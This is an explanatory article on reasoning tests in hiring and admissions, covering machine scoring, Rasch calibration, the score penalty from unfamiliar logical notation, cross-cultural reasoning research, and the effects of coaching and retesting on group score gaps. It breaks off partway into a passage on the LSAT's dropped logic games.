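# AI and machine-scored reasoning tests in hiring and admissions: disparate impact, unfamiliar notation and calibration on people

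## What a reasoning test measures and where machines enter

A reasoning test is a set of questions, called items, that people answer by drawing conclusions from the information given instead of recalling facts, usually within a time limit. Employers use these tests to narrow large pools of applicants to a number they can interview, and some universities use them alongside grades, especially for medicine and law. Graduate applicants mostly take them online, where software delivers the items and counts the right answers. In some products, software also writes the items or scores a few minutes of game play. A long-standing worry is that people who have rarely seen a test's symbols or layout can score lower than others who reason equally well.

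Leila, an invented applicant, is a history graduate who wants a trainee post at an accountancy firm. The firm emails her a link to a 20-item logic test with a 20-minute limit. Item 4 shows "A → L" above "not L", and she has to pick what follows. Leila has never seen an arrow stand for "if ... then". Given the sentences "if the alarm sounds, the door locks" and "the door is not locked", she would have answered at once that the alarm did not sound. Instead, she spends two minutes on the arrow, gets the item right, and runs out of time at item 16. She finishes with 12 right answers, one fewer than the firm requires.

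The arrow is an example of formal notation, meaning symbols that people must learn before using. Leila lost minutes to construct-irrelevant difficulty, which comes from something other than the ability the firm wanted to measure. Some applicants get help with this in advance. Imperial College London's *Mastering Online Assessments in Graduate Recruitment*, in which former master's students explain how they prepared, lists the numerical, verbal and abstract reasoning tests and the gamified assessments that a graduate should expect. A student elsewhere may first see these formats during the timed test.

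### The kinds of test

Verbal deduction is the oldest form of reasoning test. The applicant reads a few statements and decides what follows from them. For example, if all auditors are accountants and some accountants are lawyers, it does not follow that some auditors are lawyers. Law firms in Britain often use the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which has a section of deduction questions. Most British medical schools require the University Clinical Aptitude Test (UCAT), which includes such syllogisms in its decision-making section.

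Figural matrices test reasoning without words. The best known are Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a grid of four or nine cells holds abstract drawings, one cell is empty, and the test taker chooses the figure that completes the pattern. One common rule is that the third cell in a row keeps only the shapes that appear in exactly one of the first two. If the first cell holds a circle and a cross, and the second a cross and a dot, the third must hold a circle and a dot. The test taker has to infer the rule by comparing cells, then check it against the other rows. Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, list organisational selection among the uses of these tests. They explain that the tests are appealing because psychologists designed them to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying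 much on schooling.

A number series works much the same way. The next number after 3, 6, 11, 18 is 27, because the steps grow by two each time. The Criteria Cognitive Aptitude Test, an American hiring test, mixes series with verbal and spatial questions and allows 15 minutes for 50 questions, so speed matters a great deal.

A logic puzzle describes a small situation (five speakers, five slots) and a list of constraints (Ana is not next to Ben), and the test-taker works out what must or could be true. Practised solvers draw a grid and fill it in. The UCAT has short puzzles like this, and the Law School Admission Test in the United States had a whole section of them until August 2024.

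Game-based tasks are the newest. *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* (Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes two that real job applicants played. In Numerosity, players have three minutes to combine numbers to hit a target. In Shapedance, they match rotating patterns for slightly longer. Some of the team work for HireVue, which sells assessments to employers, so the paper is partly a vendor's account of this kind of product. Applicants liked the format, though some doubted that abstract games had much to do with the job.

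The best recent figures on how many employers use these tests are British. *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) surveyed members of the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a body for organisations that recruit students and school leavers. Of the 124 employers that described their selection methods for 2024/25, 40% used numerical reasoning tests, 32% critical thinking tests, 25% verbal reasoning tests and 15% game-based assessments. Many used more than one, so the percentages overlap. The tests also come early, with 26% of the employers setting a numerical test at the first assessment stage, before most candidates have spoken to anyone.

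ISE members are not typical employers, and the shares across the whole economy could be much lower. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026), from CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, describes the use of many recruitment technologies as still fairly limited, with gradual growth in online tests. But the pressure to screen applicants has grown. Graduate employers received 38 applications per vacancy in 2002/3, according to Lai and Hooley, and by October 2026 ISE (2026) put the figure at 141.

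### What a score means

A test's construct is the ability its makers set out to measure. In Leila's case, that ability is reasoning, which doesn't include knowing what an arrow means.

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the same people retake a test or answer a different set of similar items. If Leila scored 12 on Monday and 17 on Friday, having learned nothing in between, the firm could not rely much on either score. Leutner and colleagues report a test-retest correlation of 0.68 for the two games together, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation times the square root of (1 − reliability). On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, a reliability of 0.68 gives an error of about 5.7 points, so two applicants four points apart could easily swap places if they retook the test a week later.

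Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning and use given to a score. A logic test might measure deduction well and still be a poor guide to who will make a good accountant. One example of evidence about meaning comes from Leutner and colleagues, who compared scores on the games with scores on 20 conventional questions and found a correlation of 0.5. Sixteen of the questions came from the International Cognitive Ability Resource, a free test made up of rotations, letter and number series, matrices and verbal logic. The correlation means that the two measures share about a quarter of their variation (0.5 squared is 0.25), which is too little to treat one as a substitute for the other. The comparison also provides no evidence about how well anyone works.

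Evidence about an unsupervised test also depends on whether the candidate, another person or an AI answered it. ISE reports that 92% of employers suspected or confirmed candidate misconduct in their selection process in 2026, up from 78% in 2024, and that the most common form was unauthorised use of AI in interviews and online assessments.

A norm group is the set of people whose scores a new score is compared with. Leila's 12 out of 20 might beat 70% of school leavers but only 35% of engineering graduates. The cut score is the score an applicant must reach to go forward, which is 13 for Leila.

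The standardised gap, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 12, another averages 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare gaps across tests with different scales. Reviews of common selection methods find some of the largest ethnic gaps on tests of general mental ability.

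Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that a neutral rule does to a legally protected group, whether or not anybody intended it. Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women pass. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, and the women may have a claim. Under American law, a gap like this does not decide the case, since the employer can defend the test as job-related and the applicants can reply with a less harmful alternative.

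### The Rasch model

A count of right answers depends on which items a person happened to get. Twelve out of 20 on hard items may show more ability than 15 out of 20 on easy ones. Test makers deal with this by placing people and items on one scale, and the simplest way to do so is a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

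Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of a right answer is 1/2, or 50%. When ability is one logit above the item's difficulty, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance rises to 1/1.37, or 73%. When it is one logit below, the chance is 27%. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.718.

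Calibration estimates the difficulty of each item from people's answers and places all the items on a common scale. If 1,000 people with an ability of 0 tried an item and 731 got it right, its difficulty would be about −1. In practice nobody knows people's abilities beforehand, so software estimates abilities and difficulties together from the whole table of right and wrong answers.

Two features of the formula matter for someone like Leila. First, it uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and somebody has to set one, often at the average of the people who took the trial version. Second, the formula assumes that an item is equally difficult for everyone. Suppose that arrows make every item in a 20-item test one logit harder for people who have never used them.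 A newcomer whose ability matches the published difficulties would then get about 5 items right on average instead of 10. Anyone who scored the test with the published difficulties would underestimate this person's ability by one logit and could not detect the mistake from the total score.

The model also has no term for guessing, although a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. It has no term for time either, so the last four items, which Leila never saw, count as wrong answers.

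### Four jobs for a machine

"AI testing" can mean using software to write the items, score the answers, estimate how difficult the items are, or apply the cut score. A given product may use software for only one or two of these tasks, and any of them can go wrong while the others work correctly.

Writing items by machine is attractive because a matrix no longer presents a new problem once it circulates online. In the matRiks software of Epifania and colleagues, the user picks shapes and rules, and the program draws a new matrix along with wrong options modelled on common errors in Raven's tests. Their paper sorts the known rules into 17 types, from changes of size to logical operations like the circle-and-cross example above. Such a program can guarantee that an item follows its rule, but another sensible rule may fit as well, and some people may find the drawing conventions less natural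 than others do. Computer scientists have also generated huge sets of matrices to test neural networks, but Epifania and colleagues point out that these lack the validation needed for use on people.

Multiple-choice tests are still mostly scored by counting right answers, but games produce other data, such as the highest level a player reached and the share of levels won. Leutner and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used such data to predict scores on the 20 conventional questions. The 565 people who answered those questions were paid volunteers. The fitted model then became the scoring rule for applicants. It could reward anything that went along with high scores among the volunteers, which may include quick fingers or years of playing similar games. Speed does count, since Leutner and colleagues note that a player can win every level they attempt and still be too slow to play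 many.

Difficulty estimates can be wrong even when every item is sound and every answer is correctly marked, because they may describe the wrong people. Test developers can skip the trial on humans and predict difficulty from an item's rules, from expert opinion or from the answers of AI models. Epifania and colleagues think it plausible that logical rules are harder than visual ones, but they say that such assumptions cannot replace calibration on real answers. The case for caution looks stronger with AI models, because a language model trained on many logic textbooks is unlikely to have trouble with an arrow, so its answers would give little idea of how long the arrow delayed Leila. Human-normed calibration instead sets difficulties and score meanings from the answers of people like those who will take the test.

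Applying the cut score is the simplest job and the most widely automated. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) distinguishes automation, in which preset rules reject or progress a candidate, from AI, which ranks or filters people in ways it has learned from data. By that definition, 57% of numerical reasoning tests in the Lai and Hooley survey were fully automated, as were 49% of verbal reasoning tests and 35% of critical thinking tests, and none ran on AI alone. The AI figure for game-based assessments was 15%, but so few employers used games that this probably means about three firms. Half of the employers with games called the process "fully human". Since the games run on a screen, they presumably meant the decision afterwards.

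Software will apply a threshold of 13 without error, even though the test may not be reliable enough to distinguish a score of 12 from 13. Whether a person reviews the near misses depends on the employer, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has doubts about how often that happens. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles and assesses everyone who meets the basic requirements. The regulator found that some employers may believe their tools only support decisions when the tools are making them. It also found that the tension between saving time and giving each candidate real human attention was most noticeable when employers were turning people down.

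## How unfamiliar symbols and formats lower scores

Leila scored 12, one mark below the cut. The firm cannot tell from her total whether she reasons less well than the people who scored 13 or only reads arrows more slowly. Psychologists have studied versions of this problem since the 1930s, mostly with farmers, children and undergraduates. They have shown that rewording a test question can change scores a great deal, but they still disagree about why.

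### One inference in three forms

Each row of this table contains the same inference.

| Form | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical symbols | ∃x (Tx ∧ Cx) | ∀x (Cx → Kx) | ∃x (Tx ∧ Kx) |
| Abstract words | Some T are C | All C are K | Some T are K |
| Everyday case | Some of the trainees cycle to work | Everyone who cycles to work has a key to the bike shed | Some of the trainees have a key to the bike shed |

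In the top row, ∃x means "there is at least one x such that", ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". The reasoning is the same in all three rows. At least one trainee cycles, and that trainee must have a key. *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) likewise gives an inference about artists, bakers and chemists in both words and symbols.

With the symbols, the reader has to recall what four signs mean before starting to reason. The abstract words remove most of that work, but the reader still needs to know that "some" in logic means "at least one, and possibly all". The everyday version is the easiest to picture, but it tempts the reader to check whether the premises are true. Someone who cycles to work and has no key knows that the second premise is false, but has to accept it anyway. In all three forms, the reader also has to guess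 that the tester wants to know what must follow, not what is likely or worth mentioning.

Unfamiliar symbols can also lower a score by taking up time. Leila had 20 minutes for 20 items, or a minute each. If the symbols slowed her by an average of 15 seconds per item, each item took her 75 seconds and she had time for only 16. She got 12 of those right, or 75%. At that rate, she would have scored 15 with enough time to finish, two more than the firm required, assuming the last four items were no harder than the rest.

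Any of these demands is construct-irrelevant when the employer doesn't care about it. Knowing what the arrow means, for example, could be fair to test in logicians but irrelevant for trainee accountants.

### The familiarity penalty

The Rasch model subtracts an item's difficulty from a person's ability. A simple way to represent unfamiliarity is to subtract a further number, the familiarity penalty, for people who are new to the format:

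P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty − penalty)))

The penalty is zero for people who know the notation. Suppose it is 0.8 logits for newcomers. A newcomer whose ability equals the item's difficulty would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the penalty lowers that to 1/(1 + exp(0.8)), or about 31%. Over 20 such items, the newcomer would get about 6 right instead of 10.

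Unfamiliar symbols would, in effect, raise the firm's cut score of 13 out of 20 to 16 for newcomers. A person who knows the symbols needs an ability about 0.6 logits above the items' difficulty to average 13, but a newcomer with that ability averages about 9. To average 13, the newcomer needs an ability about 1.4 logits above the difficulty, and someone with that ability who knew the symbols would average 16.

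Test developers can't see the penalty in the scores if every item uses the symbols. If half the items are in plain words, the newcomer does noticeably worse on the half with symbols, and developers can look for this pattern by checking for differential item functioning. Using a single number for the penalty is a simplification, because the penalty probably shrinks as people get used to the symbols, and the number leaves out the time they lose.

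### Adults who had never been to school

Accepting a premise without checking it can be a demand in itself, as the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria found in the 1930s. He had travelled to remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia to study how literacy classes and collective farming were changing the way people thought. He told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Khamrak, a 40-year-old miller who could not read, replied that he did not know because he had never seen them. *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* (Güss, 2018) reprints a similar exchange, in which Luria said that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp. A 37-year-old villager would at first talk only about the Kashgar country.

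Counihan (2008), in *Looking for logic in all the wrong places*, reports Luria's results. Of the illiterate villagers, 60% immediately solved problems about familiar things, but only 15% immediately solved problems remote from their experience. After Luria stressed that they should go by his words, the totals rose to 100% and about 45%, respectively. Fifteen young farm activists with a little schooling solved every problem immediately. They also differed from the villagers in age and occupation, so schooling may not explain the whole gap.

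The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner did similar work in Liberia, where she classified the reasons people gave for their answers. Kpelle villagers appealed to the premises 22% of the time, Kpelle students 75% and American students 82%. In one of her problems, retold in Rozenberg Quarterly, everyone who owns a house pays house tax, and Boima does not pay house tax. People were asked whether Boima owns a house. The expected answer is no, by the same inference as in Leila's item with the arrow. Some people answered that Boima does own a house but has no money for the tax. A scorer would mark this wrong, although it is a sensible thing to say about a real neighbour.

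Counihan argues that such answers often come from a different reading of the premises rather than a failure to reason. Khamrak went on to say that, judging by the place, the bears should be white, although he had never been there. He had drawn the conclusion but was unwilling to vouch for it. In Counihan's interviews on the South African coast, people with little schooling found some "if" premises easier than "all" premises. She attributes this to ordinary talk, where "all" usually reports what somebody has observed, so listeners are reluctant to treat it as a law.

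Being able to read seems to make less difference than going to school. *Situated learning and logic* (Kurvers, 2017) compares several studies in which between 14% and 30% of non-literate adults' answers relied on the premises. In one of them, the figure was 27% for non-literate adults and 29% for people who could read the Vai script, which Liberians usually learn outside school. It was 50% for people who had learned to read at school.

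*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005) provides the best evidence against concluding from these results that school teaches people to reason. The researchers gave two groups of adults, one illiterate and unschooled and one with limited schooling, problems whose premises were either unknown to them or contrary to everyday experience. With a minimal prompt, both groups fell back on what they knew, as Luria's villagers had. When asked to imagine that the premises described a distant planet, where they had no local knowledge to check them against, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises. The prompt taught no logic, which suggests that these adults could already draw the inferences.

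Harris's *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* reports that, in a study of English and Brazilian children, a make-believe setting also eliminated the difference between five-year-olds with and without experience of school. However, the problems were short, and a good result on two premises about a planet does not establish that the same people would do as well on 20 harder, timed items.

### Guessing what the tester wants

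University students also misunderstand what testers are asking. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019) gave humanities students in Milan the argument that all flowers fade and all roses fade, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same argument about curtains would have true premises and a false conclusion. When the question was whether the conclusion followed from the premises, only 4% of students without logic training and 10% of those who had taken a 64-hour logic course answered correctly.

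The researchers then reworded the question for new groups of students. When asked whether the conclusion "necessarily" followed, 66% of the untrained and 77% of the trained students answered correctly. When asked to apply "the criteria of Logic", 41% of the untrained and 67% of the trained students did. On the Rasch scale, the gap between trained and untrained students was about 1.1 logits when the question mentioned logic and about 0.5 when it used "necessarily", and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. An employer who writes "use the rules of logic" above a test may therefore favour people who have taken a course, even if every item is in plain English.

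I would be inclined to trust the direction of this result more than its size.

Macchi and colleagues used only the invalid argument in this second experiment, so the new wording may have made students more willing to reject any conclusion, including valid ones. Macchi and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study by other researchers.

### Wason's selection task

The most famous demonstration that content matters is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A. Logic training appeared to help only a little in an experiment that Macchi and colleagues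 describe, where 13% of participants with training solved the original task, compared with 5% of those without it.

Other versions are far easier. If the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be over 18, people readily see that they should check the drinkers and the under-age customers. In *On the natural selection of reasoning theories*, Cheng and Holyoak (1989) tested four versions on 34 to 37 people each. In two of them, islanders going out at night had to tie a piece of volcanic rock around one ankle as protection against spirits, and 86% of people solved the problem whether the rock was expensive or free. A third version replaced the story with "hazardous activity H" and "protection P" but kept the purpose, and 62% solved it. When the ankle rule came with no reason, only 28% did.

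Cheng and Holyoak disputed the psychologist Leda Cosmides's view that content helps when it describes a social exchange, because evolution has equipped people to spot cheats who take a benefit without giving anything in return. Their free rock is a good counterexample, since it involves no exchange. They argued that people have general rules for permissions and obligations, which experience can teach. They also criticised Cosmides for comparing a task about catching rule-breakers with a task about whether a rule was true. But their own 28% version has a similar problem, because it presented the ankle rule as a hypothesis to test. The drop from 86% to 28% therefore reflects both the loss of a purpose and a change of task. The drop from 86% to 62%, about 1.3 logits, is a cleaner estimate of how much abstraction lowers scores.

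This dispute matters to anyone who wants to make a test fairer by rewriting it. If everyday content only makes the problem clearer, rewriting removes a penalty for unfamiliarity. If it triggers a specialized mental process for detecting broken rules, people may get the new item right without the general deduction that the old one required, and the test then measures something else.

Everyday content does not reliably narrow differences between groups either. DeShon, Smith and colleagues (1998) tested the psychologist Janet Helms's proposal that abstract items understate the ability of African Americans because they ignore the importance of social relations in African American culture. College students answered Wason items in both an abstract form and one about social relationships. The gap between Black and White students did not shrink.

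### Symbols against words

None of the studies so far used logical notation. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where some developers write specifications in Z, a language built on the symbols of logic. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, gave "if ... then" problems in Z to 40 people who had some training in it, with no time limit. The half who got problems about colours and shapes scored 79%, and the half who got problems about realistic systems, such as a nuclear reactor's controls, scored 90%.

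In the researchers' statistical model, abstract content lowered performance by 0.88 logits, close to the 0.8 in the worked example above. Self-rated novices in Z performed 1.78 logits below self-rated experts. With these figures, the researchers' formula gives an expert a 90% chance of getting the inference in Leila's item right in abstract form, and a novice a 60% chance.

The 1.78-logit difference can't be attributed to unfamiliar symbols alone, because the novices may have known less logic or been weaker reasoners. Everyone in the study read Z, so there is also no comparison with plain words. Vinter and colleagues warn against generalising from the abstract problems, because in their other experiments the abstract group often did better.

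A direct test would randomly give each applicant either a symbolic or a worded version of the same inferences. None of these experiments did that with job applicants, so they don't show how large the penalty is in real hiring.

### Formats without any logic

Symbols are only one part of a test's format. Many matrix tests have no words, but test takers still have to expect the relations between the drawings to matter more than the drawings themselves. In *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, Kroupin and Carey (2022) studied a matching task in which, for example, a pair of identical shapes goes with another identical pair. Their five experiments with adults are consistent with the idea that groups sometimes differ only in what they expect such a task to be about, not in their ability to do it. Deng, of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, likewise found that a significant proportion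 of adults matched objects that looked alike instead of matching relations.

The largest recent comparison of this kind tested executive function, the mental skills people use to control attention and switch between rules. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave standard tests to 283 children and teenagers: 76 in Britain, 73 Tsimane in Bolivia with limited schooling, and two groups from the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, one of 70 who attended good schools and one of 64 with no schooling. The comparison between the two Kunene groups is the most useful because they came from the same closely related peoples.

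In one test, children sort cards by colour and then have to sort them by shape. Nearly all British children can do this by age five. Among children over ten, 7 of the 20 unschooled Kunene children kept sorting by the old rule, as did 6 of 31 in Bolivia, 1 of 41 schooled Kunene children and none in Britain. After controlling for age and sex, the odds of switching were nearly eight times higher for schooled than for unschooled Kunene children (about two logits). In a test of memory for word lists, 35% of the British children repeated more than four words, compared with 3% in the other three groups combined.

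Kroupin and colleagues doubt that unfamiliarity with being tested explains all this. They checked that children understood the instructions, and for card sorting at least 90% of each group passed. They think school builds real skills for handling arbitrary information, but that these skills are not a universal measure of mental development. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which would be hard to explain if they had less self-control than British five-year-olds. They also imagine a herding test on which children from Boston would do very badly.

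*Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts* (Jukes, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes similar mismatches. American children were good at waiting to open a gift, while Japanese children did comparatively better at waiting to eat, which they practise at school meals. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would misjudge which children were more patient. Applicants to Leila's firm have all been to school, so the differences among them are probably much smaller than those in Kunene, but they can still differ in how often they have seen a particular format.

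### Second-language readers and disabled candidates

Different formats may penalize different people. Someone who studied mathematics in Kraków may read ∀ instantly but lose time on an English sentence with two negatives, so replacing symbols with words could lower that person's score. A blind candidate whose screen reader speaks a formula aloud has to hold its parts in memory, while a dyslexic candidate may struggle more with a paragraph than with a matrix. These predictions are plausible but untested by the experiments above, none of which compared formats for second-language readers or disabled candidates. Translation solves only part of the problem. Jukes and colleagues cite research in which examiners and the people they tested understood instructions differently even when the translation was good.

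### When the notation belongs in the test

A company that writes specifications in the formal notation Z has good reason to test whether applicants can read it. The score gap between novices and experts in Z is relevant to that job, and correcting for it would make the score less useful. The same argument could apply to admissions for a logic degree. It is weaker when the employer teaches the notation to every recruit in the first week, because the test should then measure how quickly applicants learn it.

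Abstract items may also measure general reasoning fairly well despite their odd appearance. *Conditional reasoning in language and logic* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) found that errors from everyday reasoning can carry over into formal logic, as expected if both draw on the same ability. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird point to the popularity of Sudoku, which people with no training in logic solve by pure deduction. This suggests that an unfamiliar format is not a great obstacle once the rules are clear.

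Schooling may also improve thinking itself. *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task* reports a study that tested illiterate and literate adults on problems about what one person thinks another believes. Reading ability explained 49% of the variation in scores. This is a correlation, and good readers may differ from others in many ways, but years of explaining and checking answers at school probably help reasoning at least a little.

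Experiments could distinguish these explanations by presenting the same items in words and in symbols. Suppose applicants who know the symbols and applicants who don't both get 60% of the worded items right, but on the symbolic versions the first group still gets 60% and the second gets 40%. The second group reasons as well as the first, and the symbols lower its performance by about 0.8 logits. If the second group were instead behind by the same number of logits in both forms, the symbols would not explain the gap. An employer who believes the notation matters for the job could then check whether scores on the symbolic items predict later performance better than scores on the worded ones.

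The effect of schooling is harder to study because researchers can rarely decide who goes to school. They can instead compare children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off date, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling, by giving them problems in both school-like and everyday formats. A gain only on the school-like problems would point to familiarity with the format, and a gain on both would point to better reasoning. The Kunene comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because all of its tests were school-like.

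## Teaching the format, removing it, or making it new to everyone

If a format favours people who have seen it before, test makers can teach it to everyone, drop it, or replace it with one that nobody has practised. Leila's firm could send all its applicants a page explaining the arrow, put item 4 into plain English, or rewrite the test with newly invented words and symbols. Researchers have tested each of these remedies, but have seldom tried two of them on the same people.

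### Teaching the rules

Figural matrices are easy to teach because test makers build them from a short list of rules. In *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video*, Schneider, Becker and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, one with 112 psychology students and one with 229 trainee teachers. The students first took another intelligence test, then were randomly assigned to watch either a video of less than 14 minutes explaining the rules or an irrelevant video of about the same length. On the matrices that followed, those who saw the rules video scored at least 1.19 standard deviations higher than those who saw the irrelevant one. With a difference of that size, the average student in the first group would outscore about 88% of the second.

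Nobody becomes that much better at reasoning in 14 minutes. But matrix scores still correlated with the earlier intelligence test, at about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second, and the correlation did not differ between taught and untaught students in either experiment. The matrices therefore ranked people about equally well whether everyone knew the rules or nobody did.

Scores become harder to compare when some applicants know the rules and others don't, as is usual in hiring. Suppose half the applicants have seen such a video, and that seeing it is unrelated to their ability. The video then adds variation to the scores that has nothing to do with reasoning, and the correlation with the other test falls from r to r / √(1 + d²/4). With r at 0.55 and d at 1.19, that is about 0.47. This drop is modest across the whole pool, but an untaught applicant would still be expected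 to score more than a standard deviation below a taught one of the same ability.

Which rules people are taught also matters. In *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 287 adults into four groups. One group was taught no rules. Another learned two easy rules, adding the shapes in the first two cells together or subtracting one set from the other. A third learned two difficult rules, in which the last cell keeps only the shapes that the first two cells share, or only those that appear in exactly one of them. The fourth learned all four rules. Participants then solved 26 matrices by assembling each answer from 20 symbols, so the researchers could see which rules each person had applied correctly.

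The group that learned only the difficult rules did best, getting a median of 95% of the rules right, compared with 88% for the untaught group. It also did better on the easy rules, which it had not learned. Learning only the easy rules made no detectable difference, and the group that learned all four did not clearly beat the untaught group. Krautter and colleagues suspect that people who had four rules to read paid less attention to the two they needed.

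That is a useful hint for anyone writing instructions, but it may not hold for the applicants who need them most. Nearly nine in ten participants had at least the German school-leaving certificate that qualifies for university, and many scored close to the maximum. Krautter and colleagues point out that people who find matrices harder might well benefit from learning the easy rules.

Teaching produces smaller gains on number series. In *How to Get Better* (Schneider and Sparfeldt, 2021), trainee teachers who watched a 14-minute video on writing down each step between the numbers scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than students who watched a video about matrices. They also wrote notes on more of the items, and the researchers estimated that this added about 3.4 right answers out of 71. That estimate is less certain than the overall gain, because keen students may both take more notes and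 solve more problems. The analysis also left out 18 students who had taken no notes in at least one part of the test, 13 of them from the comparison group, so the two groups were no longer quite the ones formed by random assignment.

Schneider and Sparfeldt worry that a tutorial makes people look more able than they are, so an employer could hire someone who then struggles with the work. But Leila's score understates her reasoning because of the arrow, and ten minutes of explanation would make it more accurate. Both cases can produce the same rise in marks, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether scores after teaching predict job performance better than scores before it.

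### Taking the test again

Many applicants learn a test's format by failing the test and retaking it. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier estimates that between 25% and 50% of applicants in some settings take a cognitive test more than once. Its meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations over 75 samples, according to Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018). On a 20-item test with a standard deviation of four marks, that is about one mark, the amount by which Leila fell short.

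Scores keep rising after the second attempt. In *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002) followed 4,726 candidates for law-enforcement jobs who retook identical tests, and scores rose significantly on the second and third attempts. After corrections for sampling and measurement error, the 2007 meta-analysis implies that an applicant at the 50th percentile would reach the 60th on a second attempt and the 71st on a third. An employer with a cut score at the 65th percentile would reject that person twice and accept them the third time.

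*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of machine-written test items, reports an average gain of 0.37 to 0.42 when people see the same questions again and 0.22 to 0.23 when they see different ones. Remembering answers therefore explains part of the improvement, but people evidently also learn something more general. When the new questions differ only on the surface, the gains are often almost as large as with identical questions. Some of the benefit lasts for years.

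*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible sources of gains from retesting: a real increase in ability, less interference from things like unfamiliarity, and skills that work only on that test. An applicant's second score could reflect some of each, but only the test-specific skills give an employer a clear reason to distrust it.

### Whether everyone gains equally

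Teaching or retesting narrows a gap only if the people who started behind gain more. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, by Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, studied 7,031 people who had failed the written tests for professional jobs at an American government agency and returned a year later. On the verbal test, White applicants gained 0.12 standard deviations, Hispanic applicants 0.06, and Black and Asian applicants 0.04 each. Applicants under 40 gained 0.10 and older applicants 0.01, while men and women gained about the same.

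So letting everyone retake the test may widen the gap between White and Black applicants, although a difference of 0.08 standard deviations is small. The verbal test measured grammar, spelling, word choice and the organisation of written reports, and people might learn a puzzle format more quickly than they learn punctuation. Gains can also differ between groups even when everyone has learned the same amount, because people who fail partly through bad luck tend to do better next time, moving back towards their own group's average, and those averages may differ.

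The benefit of practice may also depend on ability. Schleicher and colleagues cite a 1984 meta-analysis in which people of low, medium and high ability gained 0.17, 0.40 and 0.80 standard deviations from retesting. If practice helps strong test takers most, giving everyone the same amount will spread scores further apart. But the pattern isn't universal. In the same agency's interviews, Black applicants improved by 0.25 to 0.34 standard deviations on a second attempt, and White applicants by 0.12 to 0.14.

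Direct teaching has looked more promising than practice. *Reducing Black–White Racial Differences on Intelligence Tests Used in Hiring* (Goldstein, Yusko and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of studies on vocabulary. White participants did better than Black participants on words people had learned in ordinary life, but the difference shrank greatly on words the researchers had taught to both groups. Other studies cited in the paper found smaller gaps, or none, after everyone had learned strategies for solving the test. The results may differ because practice leaves people to work out the format for themselves, which is itself a reasoning problem, whereas teaching explains it to them.

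The wider literature is less encouraging. Cuppello, Zibarras and Corr (2025), in *Factors Related to Mean Score Group Differences on Cognitive Ability Tests*, reviewed 225 papers and identified differences in experience and exposure as factors related to group gaps. They also cite a 2001 review that found coaching had modest and inconsistent effects on those gaps. The effects were more consistent among people who were less familiar with tests, as one would expect if coaching works by removing a familiarity penalty, since people who already know the tests have less to gain.

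Krautter and colleagues note that preparation materials are often too expensive for poorer candidates, so leaving preparation to applicants favors those with more money. A 14-minute video would cost a large employer almost nothing per applicant. It would probably help most if shown during the test session, before timing begins, because a link in an email mainly benefits applicants who have free time and already know that preparation improves scores.

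### How logic games left the LSAT

The Law School Admission Test dropped its Analytical Reasoning section, a set of logic puzzles known as "logic games". A sighted candidate who had drawn the right diagram could answer several questions from it almost at a glance, while anyone without a diagram had to hold all the possible arrangements in memory.

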